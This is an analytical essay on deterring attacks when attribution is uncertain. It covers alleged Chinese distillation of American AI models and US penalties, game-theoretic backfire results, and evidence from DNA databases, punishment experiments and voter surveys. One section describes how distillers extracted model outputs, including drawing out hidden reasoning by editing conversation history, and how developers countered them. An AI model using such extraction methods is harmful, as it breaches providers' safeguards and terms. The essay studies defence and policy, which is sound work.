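The penalties imposed were badly matched to the offence. The Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies in June, a designation that Alibaba is challenging, but nothing in Freifeld's account ties it to distillation. The Commerce Department's quickest action was against Anthropic, the victim. Two days after Anthropic sent its letter, the department restricted the company's newest models, fearing that Chinese military intelligence could use them, and Anthropic disabled them worldwide.

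In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported proposals for sanctions but nothing official. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) still found no Entity List action over distillation.

On 19 November a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for certain overseas data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of advanced computing power. Lin adds in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the department issued guidance on 1 December, and that some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to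 people cited by Reuters in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

But the rule applies to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country whether or not they have distilled anything, so it gives them no reason to stop distilling. It may still slow Chinese AI development, which is its purpose. It also suggests that at least some of the accused firms are vulnerable in the sense of the Blame Game, since they depend on something Washington can take away.

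### How Beijing and the firms replied

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. According to Lin, Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. The agencies claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train the model.

US Commerce Department officials raised the practice with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official cited in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September China publicly rejected the allegations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese developers. This threat to make punishment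 more damaging to the United States bears on y in the formula above.

Critics add that the American companies also took other people's work. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Such conduct makes punishment harder to defend, much as a state's own espionage does, though it has no bearing on who distilled what.

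The accusations seem to have had some effect. Chinese developers have asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins, according to a person who spoke to Reuters for the NDTV story. They probably would not have asked if they felt entirely safe.

### Whether extraction fell

Nobody has published a count of distillation that would answer this. Anthropic's two totals, 16 million exchanges and then 28.8 million, don't show that distillation grew, because the first covers three laboratories over unstated periods and the second covers one group of operators over 45 days. Both totals include only what Anthropic noticed, so either better detection or more extraction would raise them.

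If the agencies are right, being named did not stop Moonshot, because Anthropic accused it in February, before Fable 5 came out in June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports that only one of the misuse cases the company reported between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case was illicit distillation. OpenAI also linked part of an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

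The best sign of a fall comes from Z.AI. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November but did not appear, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one person familiar with the matter cited by Reuters in The Business Times. Z.AI did not immediately comment. A single anonymous source is thin evidence, but the claim is plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects such safeguards to affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than the computing rule does, because answers from other models matter most late in training, when a developer refines how a model performs specific tasks.

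If extraction did fall, it was probably because attackers got less out of each attempt. Anthropic made its models summarise their reasoning instead of revealing it, and later stopped users from editing a conversation's history to draw the reasoning out. These measures lower G, which is one of the two remedies that Edwards and colleagues recommend. They also require much less attribution, since a filter that degrades the answers to suspicious prompts works without knowing which laboratory sent them. But developers can still buy logs of conversations that legitimate users had with American models, and Tom's Hardware considers that route much harder to close.

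### Three readings of the Alibaba campaign

By Anthropic's dates, Alibaba's campaign began two months after Anthropic publicly accused three of Alibaba's competitors. That sequence has at least three possible interpretations.

Given the previous section, the most interesting explanation is that naming some firms emboldened another, though the theory itself counts against it. If Anthropic and Washington were looking at DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Alibaba might have expected those three firms to take the blame.

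In the model of Baliga and colleagues, one suspect shields another from punishment, but in the spring of 2026 suspects faced hardly any punishment. Accounts were banned for looking suspicious, whoever owned them. Anthropic also identified Alibaba quickly, within five days of the campaign's last recorded exchange.

A second reading is that naming without a penalty changed nothing. Alibaba saw that three competitors had suffered little more than bad publicity and carried on as it would have anyway. Moonshot's continued extraction after February and the unpublished blacklist both support this. On this reading, the size of the campaign needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that there was more to gain from extraction. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day shows how closely extraction follows the value of the model.

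The third reading is that Alibaba had started long before Anthropic noticed. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI date Alibaba's distillation of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025, before Anthropic's accusations of February 2026. They place StepFun's campaign between late 2025 and early 2026. But the advisory gives no volumes for Alibaba, so a small effort in 2025 could have become a large one after February.

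Its dates also need some caution. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. Either the period is too short or the agencies mean later versions of R1 and V3.

The second and third readings are compatible, and together they fit the public evidence best: Alibaba was already distilling, and the accusations against others gave it no reason to stop. The first reading can't be excluded, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what Alibaba's traffic looked like in the weeks around 23 February. That traffic would separate the three:

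| Reading | Alibaba | StepFun and Z.AI, also unnamed in February | The three firms named in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming emboldened others | Jumps after 23 February | Jump as well | No similar jump |
| Naming changed nothing | No break at that date | No break | No break |
| Anthropic noticed late | Already high before that date | Could be either | Could be either |

To fill in the table, Anthropic would have to run its current detection methods over its old records, so that improved detection isn't mistaken for an increase in attacks. It would also have to compare any jump in traffic with the release dates of its models, because if every laboratory's traffic rose on the day a new Claude model came out, the model caused the rise. Alibaba's internal records would be even better evidence, particularly any discussion of the February accusations, but they are unlikely to become public.

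None of this would show whether a real penalty would have deterred anyone. To test that, Washington would have to punish some of the six firms for distillation and not others, and the American companies would have to measure both groups' extraction before and after. The November rule on overseas computing can't provide that comparison, because it applies to distillers and non-distillers alike.

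## The assumptions on which the backfire results rest

In the distillation dispute, it was unclear whether Washington would punish anyone. In the snippet example, the government does punish, and proof of guilt in some cases leads to more attacks. That result rests on four assumptions: the defender chooses its response after the event, attackers know what the defender's evidence can reveal, the defender has only one kind of punishment, and past behaviour does not affect what anyone does next. Real conflicts depart from all four, and some of the departures reverse the result.

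### A defender that can bind itself

If the defender can commit in advance to a punishment rule, and keep to it even when it would rather be lenient, evidence that is more informative in Blackwell's sense can't lower its payoff. It can always choose a rule that ignores the extra evidence, so that every actor faces the same risk of punishment as before and has the same reasons to attack or hold back. It would choose a different rule only if it preferred the result. This guarantee covers the defender's payoff, which includes the value of accurate punishment, but not the number of attacks.

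In the smallest game, the defender can deter every attack by committing to punish slightly more than two thirds of alarms. At exactly two thirds, attacking raises the risk of punishment by 33 percentage points, just enough to offset the attacker's gain, which equals a third of the penalty. These figures follow from the article's numbers but are not in the article.

From then on every alarm is false. The defender punishes an innocent actor at one opportunity in six, knowing each time that the actor is innocent. Over 400 opportunities it punishes an innocent actor 67 times, compared with 50 for a defender without commitment, but it suffers no attacks instead of 100.

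With the snippet, the committed defender always punishes an attack that carries the marker, and it needs to punish only a third of ambiguous alarms to remove the motive to attack. Mistaken punishments occur in one opportunity in twelve, half as often as without the snippet.

The table extends this to other shares of marked attacks. It assumes that an attack does two units of harm, where one unit is the extra loss from punishing an innocent party.

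| Attacks that carry the marker | Attacks per 400 opportunities, no commitment | Defender's loss, no commitment | Mistaken punishments, with commitment | Defender's loss, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 67 | 33 |
| 10% | 111 | 217 | 58 | 29 |
| 20% | 125 | 238 | 44 | 22 |
| 25% | 133 | 250 | 33 | 17 |
| 30% | 143 | 264 | 17 | 8 |
| More than a third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

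So a half-built forensic capability is worse than none for a defender that cannot commit, but a defender that can commit gains at every stage of building it.

Commitment doesn't mean punishing more after every signal. Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker attacks more often when the defender can commit, and that each faces at least as much punishment after some signal. But in one of their examples the defender becomes more lenient after another. The attacker has an opportunity half of the time, and the defender sees business as usual, a middling signal or a strong one. Without commitment, it punishes half the time after either the middling or the strong signal, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. With commitment, it punishes three quarters of strong signals and no middling ones, and the attacker attacks at half its opportunities. (The article gives one quarter, which is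 the share of all occasions.)

The middling signal in that example is equally common whether or not anyone attacked, so punishing in response to it deters nobody. The uncommitted defender punishes only because it expects attacks so often that it suspects the attacker anyway. More generally, Baliga and colleagues find that commitment shifts punishment towards the most informative signals. They use this finding to argue against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. The location of a server is weak evidence, and the more attacks such a rule deterred, the larger the share of its punishments that would fall on innocent actors.

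How a state could bind itself is a harder problem. Baliga and colleagues suggest publishing a doctrine that penalizes commanders who violate it, or delegating authority to the military in advance. In 2018 the US government let the head of Cyber Command make many retaliation decisions with little need to consult other agencies. Delegation changes the outcome only if the commander is more willing to punish than the government or fears the consequences of breaking the doctrine. Otherwise the commander will hesitate over the same doubtful evidence. The temptation to relent is also greatest when the rule deters attacks, because nearly every alarm is then false.

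A public promise binds a government if breaking it would be embarrassing enough. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these "audience costs" and finds evidence that they exist, but weaker evidence that they are usually large enough to hold a government to its word. Sawada and colleagues find laws and automated systems more promising, citing evidence that people perceive automated systems as a commitment. Their own proposal is milder than a binding rule of punishment because the state remains free to fight or back down. A law or program that imposed punishment after a third of all ambiguous alarms would give the full benefit in the table, but the government would have to punish actors it believed innocent. It is hard to imagine a legislature voting for that, at least where the penalty is serious.

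### When attackers don't know what the evidence can show

The backfire also depends on attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is. If the defender improves it without attackers knowing, nobody reacts to the improvement, so Blackwell's theorem applies and the change, as Baliga and colleagues note, "can only make her better off".

Suppose the United States tells nobody about the snippet. North Korea continues to attack at a quarter of its opportunities, and the United States punishes only the attacks that carry the snippet, 25 in every 400 opportunities. Punishment used to bring it neither gain nor loss on average, and now it brings half a unit for each of the 25, or 12.5 units in all. Attacks stay at 100. (This and the following figures are again calculations from the article's numbers.)

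But North Korea can see how often it is punished. It used to be punished for half of its attacks and on a sixth of the occasions when it held back. Now it is punished for a quarter of its attacks and never when it holds back. Even without knowing about the snippet, it can notice that attacking adds less to its risk than before, and then it attacks more. The United States could hide the discovery by punishing at the old rates, but it would then make as many mistakes as before and gain nothing. In this game, secret evidence helps only by changing the pattern of punishment, and attackers can eventually notice that change.

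How long that takes depends on how often the two sides clash. A state that suffers intrusions every day would reveal its new ability quickly, while one that faces a serious attack every few years might keep it secret for a long time. Baliga and colleagues consider it unrealistic that attackers would know nothing about what the defender can detect, but they expect the backfire to persist if attackers know this imperfectly.

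Evidence that would deter attacks also can't do so if it is secret. If the snippet turned up in 40% of attacks and North Korea knew this, it would stop attacking. If it didn't know, it would keep attacking until it learned from being punished. A defender therefore wants attackers to know about strong evidence but not weak evidence. The defender would claim 40% whatever the true figure was, and an attacker that understood this would discount the claim. Leon Panetta's 2012 warning that the United States could locate its aggressors had this weakness, because outsiders couldn't check it without learning how the tracing worked.

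Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, analyse the same difficulty for a defender's power to retaliate. A cyber weapon usually exploits a flaw that the target hasn't found, so demonstrating it lets the target fix the flaw. The defender can only make claims, which nobody can verify and which a weak defender can make as easily as a strong one. In their model, a defender of high or low retaliatory power first claims to be strong or admits to being weak. A single attacker hears this and decides whether to attack, and the defender then sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate. They show that there is no equilibrium in which both types tell the truth, because at least one type would always gain from being mistaken for the other.

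Defenders' claims about their strength can still be partly honest. In a numerical example from the 2019 version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, 40% of defenders are strong. Strong defenders always claim strength, and by the paper's formulas weak ones do so 44% of the time. The attacker attacks 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 77.2% in an equilibrium where it ignores the claims.

Here an admission of weakness deters the attacker more than a claim of strength does. Under the same formulas, the attacker attacks 41% of the time after an admission of weakness and 87% of the time after a claim of strength. A defender that has claimed strength retaliates whatever the evidence shows, so holding back doesn't protect the attacker. After admitting weakness, the defender retaliates only when the evidence points to an attack, which gives the attacker a reason to refrain.

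In another example, signalling raises the attack probability from 26.0% to 72.9% and still leaves the defender slightly better off, with an expected loss of 0.249 instead of 0.260. Welburn and colleagues explain that when attacks are common, the defender less often retaliates against an attacker that did nothing, and that the extra attacks come mostly when the defender is strong and gains most from hitting back. They ask whether deterrence should always be the goal.

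A difference of 4% is weak support for the backfire result. In the example, correct retaliation recovers 70% to 90% of the harm of an attack, which seems high for stolen data or a damaged power grid. The comparison also uses only one of several possible equilibria, and the theory doesn't settle which one the two sides would reach. The defender may also retaliate when it has noticed nothing, which Baliga and colleagues rule out. The sounder lesson is that a defender with something to gain from exaggerating its strength can't convey that strength through public statements alone.

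Sawada and colleagues offer a way around this. Before a state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it could adopt a rule that converts its resolve into a visible action, such as a higher military alert. Normally such an action has to be burdensome enough that a weak state wouldn't copy it. If the state can't depart from the rule, the action only has to be distinguishable from doing nothing. Sawada and colleagues study resolve rather than evidence, but a government could do something similar for forensics by letting independent examiners test its analysts on a fixed schedule and publish the results, good or bad. This would give attackers better reason to believe in its abilities than a speech would.

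### Harsher and milder punishments

In the basic model, the defender either punishes or doesn't. Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender that acquires a second weapon. They define each weapon by the harm it does to an attacker, the defender's benefit from using it on the guilty, and the defender's extra loss from using it on the innocent. After seeing the evidence, the defender uses whichever weapon it prefers, or neither.

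They prove that adding a weapon more harmful than every existing one never raises any attack probability, because at a given level of suspicion the defender either does what it would have done anyway or switches to something worse for the attacker. The new weapon may also have no effect. If the defender in the smallest game would use it only above 60% suspicion, the attack probability stays at 25%. On the basis of this proof, they give some support to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which for the first time allowed for a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, though they note that their model leaves out objections such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal.

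A milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because the defender may choose it in doubtful cases where it would otherwise use the full penalty. Baliga and colleagues describe this possibility without solving a case, but one arises in the smallest game. Suppose the defender can also impose sanctions, which do half the harm of the full penalty, carry half the extra loss from a mistake, and bring 60% of the benefit when they hit the guilty party. The defender now does nothing below 40% suspicion, imposes sanctions between 40% and 60%, and uses the full penalty above 60%.

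Sanctions after every alarm would add only a quarter of the full penalty to the attacker's expected loss, while the attacker's gain is a third of that penalty. So the defender still has to use the full penalty some of the time. With sanctions available, it waits for 60% suspicion instead of 50% before doing so, and the attack probability rises from 25% to 33%. The model assumes that an attack does more harm than punishing the culprit is worth, so the extra attacks leave the defender worse off in this example. It would do better to rule out sanctions in advance, if it could.

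The result depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If the gain is a fifth of the full penalty, sanctions alone are enough to deter. The defender is willing to impose them at 40% suspicion, so the attack rate falls from 25% to 18%. Mild penalties help deter attackers with little to gain, but they are dangerous against attackers with more to gain, who may receive a mild penalty instead of the full one.

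The milder option also changes what the snippet does. This is the attack probability in the four possible cases, with the gain again at a third of the penalty:

| Punishments available | Without the snippet | With the snippet in a quarter of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty only | 25% | 33% |
| Full penalty or sanctions | 33% | 25% |

When sanctions are available, the snippet lowers the attack probability. It ensures the full penalty for a quarter of attacks, so the defender needs to add little more punishment. Sanctions after two thirds of ambiguous alarms are enough, and the defender is willing to impose them when it is 40% sure. If the full penalty is its only option, the defender needs to be 50% sure before it will punish an ambiguous alarm.

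The numbers are invented, and other values for the sanctions would give other results. Still, the example shows that the backfire doesn't depend on the evidence alone. Before paying for forensics that give only partial proof of guilt, a government should ask whether it has a proportionate response for the cases that remain doubtful.

### When the same players meet again

A one-shot model can still apply when attacks are repeated. Baliga and colleagues point out that their game gives the same results as an endlessly repeated game in which opportunities to attack arrive at random, provided that no player's behaviour depends on past events. That condition rules out promises backed by reputation. If failing to punish could damage a defender's reputation, the defender would have a reason to keep a rule it disliked, which is a form of commitment.

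Suppose the United States has the snippet and no sanctions, and adopts the rule from the commitment example. To make it visible, it answers every ambiguous alarm with a third of the full penalty instead of punishing one alarm in three. North Korea holds back as long as the United States keeps to the rule and returns to the one-shot behaviour after the first lapse. If an attack does two units of harm, skipping one response saves the United States a sixth of a unit. The return of attacks would cost it an extra 0.58 units at every later opportunity. Even if it gave each later opportunity only a quarter of the weight of the one before, it would keep to the rule. (This too is a calculation from the article's numbers.)

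The arrangement works only if North Korea can see the alarms. If only Washington sees them, North Korea can't tell a lapse from a period in which nothing happened. Three quarters of the periods without an attack pass without an alarm anyway. So the value of better evidence in a long relationship depends on who can see it.

*The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) proves that when everyone sees the same signals, better signals widen the range of outcomes that repeated play can sustain. "Better" is meant in Blackwell's sense, as in the snippet example. Intuitively, players who receive sharper signals can agree to act on a blurred version of them and so reproduce any earlier arrangement. The wider range includes both better and worse outcomes than before, and the theorem doesn't determine which will occur.

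It also covers only strategies that depend on the shared signals. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, show that players can sometimes use information better if they also consider their own past actions. When they do, sharper signals can sometimes do harm. An earlier study by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that delaying information can help players cooperate.

When each player sees something different, the argument for sharper signals no longer holds, because nobody can make a player ignore part of what it privately knows. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) examines this case. Several cartels uncovered by the European Commission took care to hide their members' figures from one another, although economists had long thought that cartels need to watch their members closely. In the graphite cartel, members passed round a calculator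 into which each secretly entered its sales, so that they learned only the total.

Sugaya and Wolitzky separate three effects of information in a cartel. It makes cheating easier to detect, helps members set prices that suit market conditions, and helps a would-be cheat choose the best moment and price. They consider cartels that divide up the market, with each firm staying out of the others' home territory. Even without extra information, a firm notices when a rival enters its territory, and it needs no data on foreign markets to set prices at home. Extra information therefore only helps cheats, so such a cartel holds together more easily when its members know less about one another. In real cartels, they found a positive correlation between market division and coarse data, which they call weak.

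Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner describe a more direct case in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026). When a cartel that rigged bids for contracts feared defection, it kept the chosen winner's bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose. A defector who didn't know that bid might not bid low enough to win. Their model, calibrated to the cartel's bids, suggests that having the chosen winner set its bid partly at random may raise profits by about 56%.

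States resemble the cartel members more than Kandori's players in what they can see. The victim's analysts hold logs and intercepted messages, while the suspect sees at most an accusation. A government can't commit to forgetting what its analysts have told it, so Kandori's theorem offers little reassurance that sharper evidence is safe between states. But the cartel studies don't confirm the snippet result either, because the snippet harms the defender by making it reluctant to punish, and information harms a cartel by helping its members cheat.

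States resemble Kandori's players in one way. The major powers expect to deal with each other indefinitely, so they have a reason to protect their reputations. A criminal group that plans to disband after one large theft has no such reason. Governments could also move closer to Kandori's setting by publishing their evidence, so that a rival could see when an alarm went off and whether a response followed. But the attacker would also learn what gave it away. Once North Korea knew which snippet the Americans were looking for, it could leave the snippet out of its next attack.

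## What experiments and crime data show

The attack probabilities in the previous sections come from game-theoretic models, and real offenders and victims may behave differently. Nobody can run a trial on states, but economists have measured how crime responds when police get better forensic evidence, and have run laboratory games in which the evidence of wrongdoing is unreliable. Political scientists have asked voters how certain a government should be before it retaliates for a cyberattack. Much of this research supports parts of the models. Nobody seems to have tested the two predicted backfires, in which attacks rise after a defender finds partial proof of guilt, or after it notices more attacks without learning who made them.

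### Crime after DNA registration

A DNA database holds the profiles of known offenders, which police compare with traces from crime scenes. American states began building them in 1988 and extended them to more kinds of offender at different times. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, Doleac (2017) compared men released from prison in seven states in the year before an extension with men released in the year after.

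Her sample included 50,465 men convicted of serious violent crimes. The law required a DNA sample from 36% of those released before the requirement was extended and 81% of those released after. Having to give a sample lowered the chance of a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. Among 34,917 serious property offenders, the drop was 2.4 points, or 6%, but it halved and was no longer statistically significant once she controlled for the month of release.

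Convictions are an awkward measure of deterrence because a database also helps police solve crimes. An offender who commits fewer crimes but gets caught more often may have as many convictions as before. Doleac (2012), an earlier draft, reported that profiled violent offenders were more likely to return to prison than similar unprofiled ones, and attributed this to better detection outweighing deterrence. Both versions found that larger databases reduce crime rates, but their results for individual offenders go in opposite directions.

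*The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) separates deterrence from detection by studying a Danish reform. In May 2005 Denmark let police add to its DNA database anyone charged with an offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. The share of charged men who entered the database rose from 4% to almost 40% by October. The study covers 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, from two years before the reform to two years after it.

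Registration lowered the chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%, from a base of 15.3%. Over three years the drop was 4.7 points from a base of 37.5%, and only marginally significant. To isolate deterrence, Anker and her colleagues relied on the weeks the laboratory needs to process a sample. A charge brought within three weeks of a crime can't have come from a database match, so if such charges fall, offenders must be committing fewer crimes. The researchers estimate that registration made police 3 to 4 points more likely to identify the offender, and that a 1% rise in the probability of detection cuts crime by 2.7%.

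The reconviction rate fell by 71% among first-time offenders and by 30% among men with earlier charges, though the fall in percentage points was somewhat larger for the latter group.

### Why DNA is a favourable case

The models predict that this kind of evidence deters, because it exposes the guilty without casting suspicion on anyone else. It identifies suspects in burglaries that would otherwise have had none, and a match rarely points to the wrong person.

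DNA registration also differs from the North Korean snippet, whose absence makes a suspect look innocent. Danish police could already get a warrant to compare any suspect's DNA with traces from the scene, so a failure to match cleared unregistered suspects as well as registered ones. Anker and colleagues point out that registration adds matches in cases where the police had no reason to suspect the registered man.

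Offenders also knew about the evidence, as the models assume. Doleac notes that having blood or saliva taken is hard to overlook, that police seem to have stressed the purpose of the database, and that many offenders tried to avoid giving a sample.

The individual results show that naming known offenders more reliably can deter them, but the results would not reveal a backfire. If juries became more reluctant to convict without DNA evidence, for example, registered and unregistered men would both have less to fear in cases without it, and comparing them would miss the change.

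Any backfire from DNA databases would show up in total crime. Doleac studied crime rates from 2000 to 2010, using 344 observations, each covering one state in one year. States with more crime collect more profiles, which would make databases look harmful, so she predicted each database's size from the dates of legal changes and from conviction and imprisonment rates in 1999. One more profile per 100,000 residents was associated with 0.051 fewer violent crimes and 0.323 fewer property crimes per 100,000 residents a year. For the average database's growth over the decade, this implies a reduction of 7% to 45% in violent crime and 5% to 35% in property crime. The ranges are wide but exclude zero, so the benefits outweighed any backfire.

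There are faint signs of its first step, a growing reluctance to punish without proof. Doleac mentions anecdotes about jurors who have come to expect high-quality forensic evidence in every kind of case. She also examined 17.2 million reported offences and found that larger DNA databases seemed to go with a lower chance of an arrest, except for robbery, though few of the estimates were statistically significant. She offers two explanations, both consistent with the arrest figures. One is that police became more cautious about arresting people on the word of an eyewitness, which would be the same reaction the snippet produces in Washington. The other is that DNA had already dealt with the offenders who were easiest to catch and left the harder cases.

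### Shifting to people and places the database does not cover

In the American data, every major type of crime except burglary fell significantly as DNA databases grew. Doleac suggests that new, unprofiled burglars may have replaced those the databases deterred or helped to imprison. Laboratories may also have given priority to violent crimes and rarely analysed DNA from burglaries, which would have left burglars with little to fear.

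If one burglar leaves a house alone, another can still rob it, and this kind of replacement does not depend on suspicion. The model of Baliga and colleagues leaves it out because an opportunity arises at random for one attacker and nobody else can take it. Replacement seems likely where many actors want the same thing, such as stolen data that anyone can sell.

In Denmark, reported crime was around 5% lower after the reform than in April to June 2005, and reported burglaries were 5 to 10% lower. If unregistered people had fully replaced the registered ones, these totals would not have fallen. But this is only a rough check, because it compares crime before and after the reform, and something else may have changed in the same months.

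Doleac's article does not test whether offenders moved to other states. Such moves might even make the databases look more effective, because her method compares states with others in the same region and year. An offender who moved from Georgia to Alabama would lower crime in Georgia and raise it in one of the comparison states. Moving gives offenders little protection, however, because the FBI links the state databases.

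Offenders could also learn to leave less DNA. Anker and colleagues doubt that many do, because people shed skin cells constantly and removing them might mean bleaching the scene. Many offenders don't even wear gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints. Anker and colleagues add that matches between offenders and crime scenes rose substantially after the reform, but this is weaker evidence, since matches would rise with the number of registered people even if each of them became more careful. They accept that the most sophisticated offenders might try to remove their DNA. Those offenders matter most for state hacking, and deleting a telltale snippet of code is much easier than cleaning a room of skin cells.

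### Punishing on unreliable evidence in the laboratory

Most laboratory evidence comes from public goods games. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and shares out equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by keeping the money. In many versions, players can then pay to reduce someone else's earnings.

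Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied how severe punishment could be and whether players saw each other's choices accurately. When players saw choices accurately, harsher punishment led to higher contributions and higher earnings, even after subtracting the cost of punishing. In the other version, a contributor had a 10% chance of looking like a free-rider. Players who could impose a standard punishment then earned significantly less than players with no punishment option, even in the long run. Very severe punishment raised cooperation in this version, but the cost of punishing used up the gains.

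*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010), a public goods experiment, found that players were very willing to punish even when they had inaccurate information about what others had contributed. Much of the punishment fell on people who had contributed, and the option to punish then helped cooperation less than it did with accurate information, or even reduced it.

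The snippet result depends on the defender becoming more lenient when the snippet is missing. Suppose the United States kept punishing two thirds of ambiguous alarms after the discovery. An attack would then raise North Korea's risk of punishment by 42 percentage points (calculated from the numbers of Baliga and colleagues). North Korea would stop attacking, because its gain from an attack is only a third of the penalty. A victim that punishes too readily is therefore protected from the backfire, but it punishes more innocent actors. Governments are probably more hesitant to punish than laboratory players, who risk a little money rather than air strikes.

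Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, ran a 30-period game with noisy information and found that giving one player the sole power to punish stopped perverse punishment but did not raise cooperation. Economists often treat such centralisation as a form of commitment, and commitment removed attacks altogether in the previous section's calculations. The results may differ because the committed defender in those calculations follows the best possible rule, while the punishers in the experiment were given no such rule. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let players choose between groups with and without a central authority. The authority's popularity depended on how well players could observe one another and on whether it avoided punishing those who cooperated.

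### Wrongful and missed punishment

In Ambrus and Greiner's experiments, the noise made innocent people look guilty. Sousa (2010) studied the opposite error and found that sanctions did not sustain cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free-riders often went unpunished. Either error can therefore make a system of punishment fail, but these games differ too much to show which does more damage.

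In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012), Rizzolli and Stanca ran two experiments in which participants could steal from one another. They varied the chance of punishing someone who hadn't stolen and the chance of failing to punish someone who had. Both errors weakened deterrence significantly, and wrongful punishment weakened it more.

The comparison of probabilities in the first section treats the two errors as equally harmful. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the asymmetry between them entirely to expected utility, the standard economic measure of how much people value uncertain outcomes. This could happen because an honest participant is poorer than a thief, so the same fine hurts more and each wrongful fine does more to weaken the incentive to be honest.

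Rizzolli and Stanca fixed the error rates in advance, so the effect they found comes only from the would-be thief's response and should add to the one in the model. That would strengthen the case for reducing false alarms, which already lowers attacks more than better detection does in the smallest game. Because the error rates were fixed, their experiments can't show a backfire, which requires a punisher who reacts to the evidence.

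*Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015) reports an experiment in which one player could take money from another, and a third person saw uncertain evidence and decided whether to impose a sanction. Better evidence made punishment more likely. The size of the sanction and the harm done made no difference, although in economic models they should. Potential takers responded strongly to the expected chance of punishment but not to how large it would be.

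This partly matches the smallest game, where raising the penalty doesn't change how often the attacker attacks. But in that game the defender offsets the larger penalty by punishing less often, which these punishers didn't do. Their behaviour suggests that they used a fixed standard of proof, and partial evidence is most likely to backfire for defenders who do that.

### How certain voters want to be

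*Cyberattacks and public opinion*, published in the Journal of Peace Research in 2024, examines the threshold at which American voters support punishment. The 2,025 respondents compared pairs of hypothetical scenarios and said which response they preferred. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% certain that the United Kingdom had in the other. The scenarios also varied the means of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

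Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, as the model requires. If it falls smoothly, the public resembles the "gradual" defender from the section on certain evidence, for whom a partial marker strengthened deterrence. But average support can change smoothly even if each voter has a sharp threshold. Suppose each voter supports retaliation only above some level of certainty, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 40% and 90%. Average support then rises steadily across that range, but a government that acts only with majority support would retaliate only above 65% certainty. It would be the "abrupt" defender, for whom the marker weakened deterrence. Predicting whether a marker would weaken deterrence therefore requires knowing how officials turn public support into decisions.

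Uncertainty also reduced support for retaliation more when the suspect was an ally. Georgia Tech reports that the distinction between allies and rivals mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. A defender may reasonably demand more proof against an ally, because wrongly punishing one does more harm. But the same evidence then deters an ally less than a rival, and an attacker has a reason to make its intrusion look like an ally's.

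Other surveys suggest that certainty is only part of what voters weigh. *Responding to uncertainty* argues that the covertness of an attack, meaning the certainty and timing of its attribution, affects escalation more than whether the attack is digital or physical. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported that Americans were highly sceptical of retaliating for the 2020 intrusion into government networks through a software supplier, although surveys repeatedly find them quick to support retaliation for physical attacks. The threshold for retaliation may therefore be higher for an intrusion than for a bombing, whatever the evidence. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* examined whether endorsements by parties, intelligence agencies and independent groups change how far people trust an attribution, and found opinion polarised, particularly about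 the threat from Russia. In the model, suspicion follows from the evidence by Bayes' rule, but voters may disagree about how much weight the evidence deserves.

All of these respondents judged attacks as outsiders who would not bear the consequences of retaliating, and no attacker could adapt to their answers. The surveys can therefore test the model's account of how defenders behave, but not how attackers react to that behavior.

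### A direct test of the backfires

*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023) may be the closest existing experiment to a test of detection without identification. Players in a public goods game saw the group's exact total contribution but only noisy signals of each member's contribution, so they could tell that someone had held back without knowing who. The experiment varied which punishments were available but did not vary the quality of the evidence.

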